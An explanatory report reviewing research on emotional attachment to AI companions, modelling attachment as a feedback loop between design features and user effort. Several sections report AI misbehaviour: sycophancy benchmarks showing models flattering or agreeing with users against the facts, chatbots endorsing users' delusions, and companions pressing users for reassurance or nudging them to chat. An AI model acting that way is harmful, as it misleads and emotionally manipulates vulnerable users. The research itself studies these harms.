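# Feedback loops between people and AI companions: how design features and user effort together produce emotional attachment

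## AI companions, attachment and investment: the background

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are sold for that purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes Rob, a software engineer in the western United States who wrote the platform that runs his AI girlfriend, Lani. The platform uses several large language models at once (programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies). Lani is portrayed as a 27-year-old theatre enthusiast, and Rob sometimes talks to her aloud while driving. Their relationship had lasted 18 months when Tait wrote about it. It began while Rob was looking after two unwell relatives and felt that his family and support system were failing him.

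Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, also became romantically attached to an AI without planning to. In 2023 she started using AI for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, personable, and in November 2025 she and a customised version of it called Theodore exchanged declarations of love. Her husband works long hours, and her friends and family live in another country.

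Both the software and the user contribute to bonds like these, and researchers disagree about how much each matters. In a March 2026 interview study, Pang, Gao, Wang and Hui argued that people's work on the chatbot changes its replies, which deepens their feelings and leads them to work on it more.

An affordance, or design feature, is something that a system makes possible or easy for a user. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a study of social anxiety and resilience, lists the affordances that generative AI combines in one product: constant availability, dialogue that follows the context, personalised responses, practical help and something close to social interaction. User investment is the time, effort, private disclosures, money or imagination that a person puts in. Emotional attachment is a felt bond, which shows when someone seeks out the AI for comfort and feels distress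 at being separated from it.

Affordances and investment are sometimes hard to separate. For example, a text box for naming the chatbot is a design feature, but choosing the name and treating the chatbot accordingly are investments by the user.

### How many people use AI this way

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, provides the broadest recent count and finds that 27% of adult internet users in the United States turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults in May 2026 and matched them down to a sample of 4,031 (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Of these, 1,000 qualified as companion users and answered the full questionnaire, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The share of companion users was highest among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) and 18 to 29 (36%), and it fell to 14%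 among those over 65. Men qualified somewhat more often than women.

The 27% is a broad group because it includes anyone who had used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, such as amusing themselves. Two thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment, but far fewer had used it to discuss their feelings (32%), for company when lonely (20%) or for romantic chat (9%). So about 5% of all adult internet users turn to AI when lonely, and between 2% and 3% use it for romance. Among the companion users, 31% considered their AI a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters.

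Self-reports may also miss much of the companionship use. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues of chat logs and users' own accounts. Companionship-style behaviour appeared in the logs of 92.9% of users, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Part of that gap must come from how broadly the researchers defined "companionship-style", but people who think of the chatbot as a tool evidently confide in it too.

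AI companion use is higher among teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 (Robb and Mann, 2025). Of those surveyed, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily, but only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support.

Much of this use takes place on general assistants. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not show where the intimate conversations happened. Interviews provide some of that information. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 committed users of ChatGPT and of Replika, which its maker markets as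 a companion, and interviewed 30. They found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant.

User counts for the dedicated apps vary too widely to be of much use. De Freitas reports 2.5 million Replika users, Manoli and colleagues report more than 30 million by August 2024, and Singapore Management University repeats a claim of more than 42 million. The figures probably differ because the smallest counts people who still use the app and the others count everyone who ever signed up.

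Rob's effort is unusual even among companion users. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. So most people who use AI for company have done little to deliberately shape it, though they may have put a lot of effort into talking to it.

### What counts as a heavy user

Researchers have no shared definition of a heavy user. Manoli and colleagues set one of the few explicit thresholds, more than three hours a week for at least a month, but many people would not consider that heavy, since it is only about 26 minutes a day. Others go by frequency, and 36% of Elon's companion users opened a chatbot daily for any purpose. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people that instead measured typical session length and related it to problematic use and loneliness.

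Some studies use a questionnaire to measure dependence rather than time spent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions one in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A scale on which so many users score above zero is measuring something much more ordinary than a clinical problem. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* cautions against reading such a score as addiction or harm, and distinguishes it from hours of daily use.

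These measures identify different people as heavy users. A programmer who consults ChatGPT all day is a heavy user by time spent but may feel nothing for it, while someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night may find it very hard to give up. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in managing one's emotions. A result about heavy users therefore applies to heavy use as the study measured it, and may not hold under a different measure.

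### Why a machine can feel like company

People responded socially to computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had students take a lesson on a desktop computer and then rate how well it had taught them. Students who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. The students were experienced computer users and did not believe that computers had feelings. Nass and his colleagues summed up this and similar results in the phrase "computers are social actors". They argued that a few social cues, such as language and taking turns, trigger habits people learned with one another, without any need to believe that the machine has an inner life. Modern chatbots supply many of these cues. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist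 at the University of Texas, told Tait that they tend to be positive, readable and coherent, and that developers tune them to be social agents. However, the Stanford experiments were short and measured courtesy. They help explain why a first conversation with a chatbot feels social, but not why Rob was still using one after 18 months.

Researchers often apply the idea of a parasocial relationship to lasting bonds with AI companions. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced it in 1956 to describe the one-sided intimacy that television viewers felt with presenters who did not know they existed. The idea only partly fits AI because chatbot users, unlike television viewers, influence each reply by what they type and can rewrite a character they dislike. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, keeps the parasocial label for a non-reciprocal bond but adds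 that the bond forms through direct interaction. *What is Digital Attachment?*, a preprint, treats the bond as distinct from parasocial ties and counts "reciprocal responsiveness" among its defining features.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because "reciprocal" has two meanings. A chatbot is reciprocal in that it responds to the particular person, but not in the way that friends are, since it has no needs that the user must meet and gives nothing up. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* draws on relationship research to make this point, saying that such systems may emulate some functions of a close relationship without mutual obligation or sacrifice. A fan's bond with a presenter has neither kind of reciprocity, a friendship has both, and a bond with an AI companion has only the first.

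### Attachment, addiction or neither

In everyday speech, attachment means fondness. In psychology it is narrower. Attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain the tie between infants and their carers, holds that people under stress seek out a figure whom they regard as protective. Psychologists recognise the bond by four markers:

- proximity maintenance: the person tries to stay close to the figure;
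- separation distress: absence or loss causes grief and longing;
- safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort when upset;
- secure base: the figure's support gives the person the confidence to explore and act independently.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four features of attachment. For proximity, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily and in some cases kept it open while they worked. In a separate survey, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. For separation, he and his colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users expected to be no more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing other favourite products, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and less than only a pet. This contrast is his strongest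 evidence, because it separates grief from a customer's annoyance. For the safe haven, he cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness. He concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative of the four.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they draw out unusually strong attachment behaviour. He argues that they combine qualities that other targets of affection have only in part. A companion app answers at any hour, seems to understand, and expresses approval, whereas celebrities do not answer, pets cannot put sympathy into words, and human friends are sometimes busy or critical.

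A critical review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* was more sceptical. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they assessed 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed, against strict definitions of attachment and addiction, and that the studies did not establish either. The reviewers describe a wide spectrum of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder, and criticise researchers for using "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon's review of 30 studies, had similarly found that work on emotional bonds with robots rarely rests on attachment theory.

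The review does not present its 12 studies as exhaustive, and its sources had to be verified again after the records of the original search were lost. The studies are divided among robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems, so there are few on any one technology. The review covers work only up to 2025, before the mourning study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated attachment in the strict sense, which leaves open whether such attachment exists.

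De Freitas and the reviewers apply the same four markers but disagree about the standard of proof. De Freitas relies largely on separate studies of separate groups, so a sceptic can fairly ask for one group of users who show all four markers at once. His strongest evidence also comes from Replika. When the same researchers asked ChatGPT users about closeness, those users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Much companionship now happens on general assistants, so "hyper attachment" may describe a committed minority rather than the typical companion user.

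The argument over addiction is similar. Psychologists generally use the word only when a person loses control of a habit, neglects other things for it, or continues despite real harm. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some chatbot users fit that description, and group them by what keeps them using chatbots: escapist roleplay, a pseudosocial companion, or an endless chain of questions. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the team analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards, in which people described chatbots dominating their thoughts and failed attempts to quit. Because the researchers selected posts for their relevance to addiction, the sample can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are or whether chatbot addiction is a disorder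 in its own right.

Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal of chatbots to users getting exactly what they want with almost no effort. Rob's case seems to conflict with this, because he wrote a whole platform. But both may be true of the same person, who gets each reply with no effort but has spent months working on the character behind it.

As defined at the start, "emotional attachment" means that a person seeks the AI for comfort and is distressed when separated from it. These are two of the four markers of attachment, safe haven and separation distress, so the term leaves open whether the bond is attachment in Bowlby's full sense. This report uses "addiction" only where a study reports loss of control or continued use despite harm.

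## The feedback loop, step by step

In a self-reinforcing loop, a rise in one quantity causes changes that raise it again. For example, a microphone too close to a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound, which makes the sound louder still. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, argue that romances between people and chatbots have this structure, and that the user's own effort is part of the loop.

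The team interviewed 30 people in an ongoing romantic or intimate relationship with a chatbot, for more than 62 hours in total. They found participants through Xiaohongshu (rednote), a Chinese lifestyle platform where users swap prompts and post about their AI partners. The relationships had lasted from one to 58 months. Most participants were women, almost all were under 35, and ten also had a human partner. Some used ChatGPT, and others used Chinese products such as Xingye and Doubao.

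The researchers contacted more than 200 bloggers to recruit 30 publicly committed users, each with at least ten posts or comments documenting the relationship. Three coders independently labelled the fifteen longest transcripts and agreed on a list of themes, which two researchers then applied to the rest. The researchers belong to the culture they studied, and two of them had experimented with AI intimacy themselves. They believe this made participants more candid, but concede that it could have biased their analysis towards favourable readings.

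An earlier study by three of the same researchers describes an early version of this idea. *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) analysed 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments from Xiaohongshu, along with interviews with 23 people, 12 of whom had AI partners. It describes a two-way process in which the user's messages shape the AI's replies, and the replies change the user's picture of who the AI is. The 2026 study adds the labour that users put into keeping this going. AI partners called Warm and Zero appear in both papers, as does the same remark comparing Warm with the speaker's husband. The two studies evidently share some interviewees, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

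### One turn of the cycle

Pang and colleagues assembled the cycle from different people's accounts rather than following any one person through all of it, so the examples below come from several participants.

The loop starts with features that make contact easy. One man chose a ready-made character, so he needed no skill at writing prompts. Her unspoken thoughts appear in brackets beside her speech. When they role-played a trip to a hotpot restaurant, he read that she wanted beef tripe and ordered it, and she praised him for remembering what she liked. He said his former girlfriend had always made him guess.

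Then the user begins to work on the relationship, often by designing a character. Of the 30 participants, 19 did this with their own emotional needs in mind. One woman who had left a violent boyfriend gave her chatbot his personality, then gradually reshaped it into a calmer partner who gave her advice. Users also correct the chatbot's replies. One participant compared this to being a film director, rewriting or regenerating any reply that strays from the storyline.

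Users also reassure the AI. A chatbot called Orion generated a message saying that its user's habit of abandoning things upset it, and asking whether her interest would last one year, two years, or only until she found a more advanced AI. The researchers found such emotional upkeep, which includes soothing the AI's apparent fears and managing its jealousy, in 16 of the 30 interviews.

Boundary work, which means treating the AI's words as having real consequences, appeared in 14 interviews. One woman modelled her chatbot on a man who had turned her down, and wrote into the prompt that he did not like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend, the chatbot said no, and she felt rejected all over again even though the refusal followed from her own instruction. When Orion lost track of its history with its user because the model can take in only a limited amount of text, she explained the lapse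 as amnesia from a car crash in their role-play. Seven participants invented explanations like this for technical faults. Pang and colleagues argue that boundary work gives the cycle its emotional weight, because without it a broken promise from a chatbot would be just a wrong output.

The replies change as the user contributes more, since prompts, stored memories and earlier messages all affect what the model writes next. One participant's chatbot brought up films and art exhibitions that the two had discussed, and he said this made him feel that his partner truly existed.

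As the replies fit the user better, the user's feelings grow stronger. One man told his AI partner about a future in which he married a real woman. The AI replied that it would always be waiting for him. He called this a "breaking point", after which he could not see the AI as unreal.

Stronger feelings then lead users to put in more effort. The same man said it would be irresponsible to abandon her. A woman whose chat history exceeded five million words after about four months lectured her AI partner about the weight of promises so that he would stop making empty ones. The chatbot responded by vowing lasting commitment, and she came to describe the bond as a spiritual symbiosis. Her account is probably the study's closest example of the full cycle in one person: she felt responsible, she worked on the chatbot, its replies changed, and her sense of the bond deepened.

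However, deeper feeling led some users to spend less effort on prompts. Six participants emptied their prompts altogether because controlling the AI had come to feel wrong. Orion's user said her early prompts were very strict, but eventually even giving him one felt like bullying. Wang and colleagues had also met users who deleted labels such as "boyfriend" from their prompts, and one who consulted her AI partner before moving the relationship to another platform. Other work, such as consulting the AI or explaining away its lapses, could still continue. A researcher who measured investment by the hours people spend on prompts would therefore see it fall as attachment grew.

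Some of this labour may also be rarer than the Pang interviews suggest. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), only four people (7.7%) described comforting the AI, although 42 (80.8%) relied on it heavily to manage their emotions from day to day. Pang and colleagues used a broader category and recruited especially devoted users, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, the comparison shows that people can come to depend on a companion without soothing it. Any loop in their case must involve other kinds of effort, such as confiding.

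Sometimes the companion prompts the user's effort. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), another interview study, describes companions whose messages made their love conditional on the user's investment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Another participant thought that unprompted messages from a companion might partly be the platform's way of nudging users to chat. In these cases the user still makes the effort, but the product elicits it, so it is hard to attribute to either alone.

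### What "closing" the loop means

Pang and colleagues list four features that sustain these relationships: the chatbot is always available, its character is easy to change, talking to it costs little, and it causes little social friction. They argue that these features alone cannot explain the loop, and that the user's investment "truly closes" it. They reason that a new chatbot offers much the same thing to everyone. Its replies come to reflect the user, and can move that person in particular, only after the user has put in a character, a history and a set of expectations.

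The interviews give this some support, because people with access to the same products came to see their AI partners very differently. Some regarded theirs as a soulmate, while one compared hers to a host hired at a bar.

But the word "closes" overstates the role of investment, since breaking any link would stop the loop. The study includes cases where the product's side failed while the user was still willing. After a model update, one woman felt that a customer service representative had replaced her lover. Another participant kept changing models because the voices sounded wrong to her, and stopped dating the AI each time. She called this a loop too, although her effort never turned into affection.

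The more modest claim that no single feature produces the bond, and that a complete account must include the user's effort, is still plausible. Pang and colleagues also propose an "AI Amplifier Effect", in which the loop intensifies whatever psychological course the user was already on.

The loop can work without the model itself learning from each romance, though both of their papers imply such learning when they describe the user's messages as training data that improves the AI partner's responses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes changing a model's parameters from adapting within a conversation and from retrieving stored information about the user. Either of the last two is enough for a person to influence later replies. The same paper suggests that chatbots may create tighter feedback loops than social media, because a chatbot can write a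 new reply to suit what the person has just said, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. It presents this as a hypothesis about design and does not measure the effect.

### A small model of the loop

*Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, an article on media research, gives several reasons why most self-reinforcing loops do not run out of control. Some loops correct themselves, as when a user gets bored with repetitive recommendations and goes elsewhere. Effects also tend to shrink with repetition, and outside influences such as work and other people keep interrupting the loop.

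A little arithmetic shows what decides whether a loop levels off. The model here is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from Pang and colleagues. Suppose that the hours a person puts into an AI companion follow this rule:

effort next week = base effort + g × effort this week

Base effort is the effort a person would put in regardless of what happened the week before. The loop gain, g, is the extra effort that one extra hour of effort this week produces next week, after one pass through the cycle.

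Take a base of one hour and a gain of 0.8. The person spends 1 hour in the first week, 1.8 in the second and 2.44 in the third. The increases get smaller each time, and effort settles where next week's figure equals this week's. At that point effort = base + g × effort, which rearranges to:

resting level = base effort ÷ (1 − g)

With these numbers, the resting level is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five hours a week. The table shows how much the resting level depends on the gain when the base stays at one hour.

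| Loop gain (g) | Where weekly effort settles | Time to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 1 week |
| 0.8 | 5 hours | about 3 weeks |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | about 7 weeks |
| 1.0 | nowhere: it rises by an hour every week | – |
| 1.1 | nowhere: it passes 40 hours in week 17 | – |

If the gain is 1 or more, effort grows until the person runs out of time. With a lower gain it levels off, though it may still take up much of the person's free time. A loop can therefore be strong even when effort is steady, and someone who has spent ten hours a week on a companion for a year might still be in one.

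The gain is itself the product of three links:

g = (better-fitting replies per hour of effort) × (feeling per improvement in the replies) × (hours of effort per unit of feeling)

Suppose the three links are 2, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to a gain of 0.8. Now a company introduces a warmer voice, and the same replies produce 12.5% more feeling. This raises the middle link from 0.5 to 0.5625 and the gain from 0.8 to 0.9, which doubles the resting level from 5 hours to 10. A 12.5% rise in either of the other links would have the same effect, and a 4% rise in all three would have almost the same effect. A small change matters more when the gain is closer to 1. For someone who starts at a gain of 0.5, the same 12.5% increase raises the resting level only from 2 hours to about 2.3.

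Because the links multiply, the effects of features and effort do not simply add up. Better memory may do little for a person who never confides anything, and a devoted user will get little back from a chatbot that forgets everything. If any link is zero, the gain is zero, which roughly describes the woman who kept changing voices and whose effort produced no lasting feeling. The shares of attachment that come from the design and from the user are not fixed, since the effect of each depends on the level of the other.

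The model treats an hour spent writing a prompt the same as an hour spent chatting, so it cannot represent the users who gave up prompts as their feelings grew. It also holds the gain constant. In practice the gain would probably fall as novelty wore off and spare time ran short, so even a person who began with a gain above 1 might eventually level off.

### Telling a loop from a habit

The same formula shows why heavy use is poor evidence of a loop. Three people could each spend ten hours a week on an AI companion for different reasons. The first has a base effort of one hour and a gain of 0.9, and the second has a base of two hours and a gain of 0.8. The third has a base of ten hours and no gain, perhaps because talking to the chatbot has become a fixed part of the evening.

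Loneliness could make effort and attachment rise together across a population even if neither affects the other. In a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Isolated people may both talk to chatbots more and grow fonder of them.

Interviews cannot separate these possibilities. Pang and colleagues spoke only to people whose relationships were still going, so they missed anyone whose interest had faded for good. They also had no comparison group of people who used the same apps without falling in love. Participants reconstructed months of events from memory. Even Orion's user, who mentions strict prompts, reassurance, invented amnesia and finally no prompts, gives too few dates to show whether each round of work followed a rise in feeling. The researchers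 asked participants for a memorable screenshot, post or anecdote, but did not systematically compare replies before and after a user's work, so most of the evidence that effort changed the replies is the user's own impression. The team had also drawn themes such as emotional labour from posts on the platform before writing the interview questions, which made them more likely to hear about it. The interviews are useful for identifying the kinds of work people do, which a later study would need to measure.

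Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* recommends breaking a loop between people and machines into falsifiable questions about each stage. For AI companions there would be three: whether replies fit better after a person puts in more effort than usual, whether that person's attachment rises when replies fit better, and whether more effort follows when attachment rises. The answer to each must be yes within the same person over time, so a finding that devoted users feel more than casual ones doesn't answer any of them.

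This calls for many measurements of each person. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* points out that even large surveys usually have only a handful of rounds, and recommends following fewer people much more closely. Researchers can send short questions to participants' phones several times a day, or ask participants to donate their chat histories. The two methods work well together because chat logs record effort and replies but not feelings, while phone questions can capture feelings but become tiresome after a few weeks.

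Even a year-long survey can be too coarse to show each step of the loop. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the study was exploratory and surveyed people four times. People who felt less connected on a broad measure of social connection later used social chatbots more, which fits the idea that lonely people seek out AI. Greater chatbot use also predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Unlike a one-off survey, the study could examine which came first, chatbot use or loneliness. But it leaves open whether a person's effort changes the chatbot's replies and whether those replies lead to more effort.

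An interruption would be more informative. Suppose all three ten-hour users lose access for a week. Under the model, the one with a fixed habit immediately returns to ten hours, while the one with a gain of 0.9 restarts at one hour and takes about seven weeks to get halfway back. Real recovery would be faster because feelings would outlast a week without access, but a gradual recovery would still look different from an immediate one.

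The closest thing to a direct test of this loop concerns delusions rather than attachment. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. They used a language model to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, then compared two statistical models of how these messages followed one another. In the first, the person and the chatbot influenced each other. The second was identical except that it removed the chatbot's influence on the person, as if the chatbot only echoed the person. The two-way model fitted the logs far better.

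A person's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If companion chatbots behave similarly, a character may stay affectionate largely because its earlier messages were affectionate, even when the user does little to sustain it. Researchers who overlook this could wrongly attribute the chatbot's consistency to the user's effort.

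Mehta and colleagues caution that the right order in time is necessary for a loop but not sufficient, because something outside the conversation, such as a run of sleepless nights, could drive both sides. Their sample was also small and came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An experiment would give stronger evidence, but deliberately feeding someone's delusions would be unethical. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) instead simulated 300 conversations and found that paranoia in the user's messages raised paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. Because the users were simulated too, the result shows how readily a chatbot adapts but not how a person would respond.

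Researchers could test for a loop by recruiting new users, giving half of them a chatbot that remembers and half one that does not, and recording how much effort each group chooses to put in over several months. They could also have some people write their own character while others receive a finished one. If there is a loop, effort should increase more where the chatbot's replies can reflect it. If the effort comes from habit or from loneliness people already had, the groups should put in similar amounts. Removing the chatbot's memory for people who are already attached would be harder to justify, given how badly Pang's participants took such losses.

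De Freitas describes a preregistered trial that tested whether contact alone is enough to start the loop. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. For the average person, then, three weeks of assigned conversation does not seem to start a self-reinforcing loop. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and the trial had them chat with one without designing it or looking after it. Those who wanted social connection also saw the chatbot as more human. If people put more effort into a partner who seems real, the loop would be stronger for these participants.

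## How a user's work changes what the AI says

A large language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can get different replies. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and on the context, which is all the text the model takes in before it writes.

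For an AI companion, the context usually includes the company's own instructions, the persona prompt, stored memories and the conversation so far. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests of stored memories, describe each reply as a random draw that depends on the model and its prompt. With all four kinds of text written out, that is:

reply ~ model(instructions, persona, memories, conversation)

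The symbol ~ stands for a random draw. Users can change much of what is inside the brackets, but the weights stay the same throughout a chat. So users who say they are "training" a companion by chatting with it are changing its context. The theoretical paper *Affective Playbor and the Mediatization of AI Companionship* (Xie and Wang, 2026) calls this navigating an interface rather than modifying a model. If a user deleted the persona, the memories and the chat history, the same model would reply as it would to a stranger.

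### Writing a persona

A persona prompt has a lasting effect because the software normally includes it in the context for every reply. Research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth, shows how much such standing instructions can change a model's answers. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran eight recent models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for an answer that the facts did not support. Under an ordinary system prompt, GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. With an instruction to put accuracy first, the rates fell to 3.1% and 7.4%.

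The accuracy prompt also made the replies colder. In 110 other conversations, which tested whether a reply properly acknowledged what the user had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt asked for both firmness and warmth, and it cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making it colder than it was originally. The researchers tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so an ordinary user's prompt might not work as well. None of the prompts described a romantic partner, but the results show that one model can be flattering, cold or fairly balanced depending on its instructions.

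Users want different things from those instructions. For *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customised a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. Some wanted emotional support or companionship, while others wanted reliable answers, playfulness or an AI that would push back. Lasting customisation was uncommon even among people with experience of social AI. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, the researchers screened out 858 after asking whether they had personalised an AI beyond one-off prompts.

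Many of the 169 users described customisation as a joint effort with the AI. When a chatbot suggests its own traits and the user pastes them into the persona prompt, the model has written part of a persona that appears to be the user's work. On Character.AI, someone else may have written the character, because users can publish characters for others to chat with. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions from the platform's Reddit forum and described users as both performers and directors. Users play a role, often one unlike their offline identity, and also shape the character who answers, so the model replies as one invented character to another. Because forum posts show what people chose to tell other fans, they are better evidence of the kinds of identity work that exist than of what happens in a typical chat.

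Users may still need to correct a character after writing its persona. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) cites earlier findings that models drift away from an assigned role over long conversations. This drift gives users a practical reason to keep correcting the character, apart from their feelings for it.

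### Setting the tone, regenerating and editing

Users also influence replies through the way they write. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, so a conversation full of pet names and tender messages makes another tender message more likely. In the delusion logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot had an estimated half-life of less than half a chatbot turn, compared with about two and a half turns for the chatbot's own messages. On average, the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If the effect of a user's affectionate messages fades as quickly, a user who relies on tone alone has to keep writing affectionately.

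Regenerating lets users choose which replies stay in the conversation. Suppose that 30% of the replies a model might write would suit the user, and that the user keeps pressing the button until one does. If each draw is independent, the chance of getting a suitable reply within n draws is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

If 30% of replies suit the character, the chance of getting at least one suitable reply is 30% with one draw, 51% with two, 66% with three, 76% with four and 83% with five. Drawing again doesn't make the model any better at playing the character, since each draw comes from the same distribution. But the software then adds the chosen reply to the context for the next reply. If this raises the share of suitable replies from 30% to 40%, five draws would produce at least one 92% of the time, and the average number of draws needed would fall from 3.3 to 2.5.

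Each extra draw adds less benefit than the last, falling from 21 percentage points for the second to 7 for the fifth. In terms of the loop gain, each further hour of regenerating therefore brings a smaller improvement, unless the chosen replies improve the odds for later ones. Some users apparently persist anyway. Xie and Wang describe a user regenerating 10 to 30 times to get the right voice for a "tsundere" character, a type from Japanese animation who is cold on the surface and warm underneath. They present this as a typical sequence but did not count anyone's attempts. That many attempts would make sense for a rare voice. If only 10% of replies had it, a user would have a 65% chance of getting it within ten draws and a 96% chance within thirty.

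Editing is more direct because the user writes the reply they want from the chatbot, and the model then treats it as its own earlier message. Given the results from the delusion logs, an edited reply may influence the character for longer than a request to behave differently would. Nobody appears to have tested this with companions.

### Saving memories

Chat histories become too long or get left behind in old conversations, so many products store short notes about the user. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT can extract these notes after each turn and Claude can do so at the end of a session. They report that the usual design adds the notes as text to the start of later conversations. A note such as "the user is vegetarian" then affects the next recipe without the user repeating it.

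A chatbot's memory is only partly the user's deliberate work, because the software also saves some passing remarks without being asked. *PersistBench* tested 18 models with prompts designed to make them wrongly use memories from one area of life in another, such as memories of school in an answer about romance. The median failure rate was 53%. This is a fault in a work tool, but a person attached to a companion might take the same reply as proof that it knows them.

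### How memory and profiles change agreement

Researchers have mostly measured agreement, which is easier to score than whether a reply sounds like a particular character. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the most realistic material. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

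The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint at any wrongdoing. Each model answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile summarising the student.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
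|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it was based on. But the researchers introduced the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Two other results are consistent with this. How well a model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed with them. Filler conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1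 Mini. Some of the extra agreement that a long-term user gets may therefore have little to do with what they have told the AI about themselves.

How closely a model mirrored a person's opinions did depend on what that person had revealed. The students rated how well the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Having the conversation in the model's context made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. The team tested this on only two models and did not measure whether chatbots copied the students' style or mood, which probably matters more in a romance.

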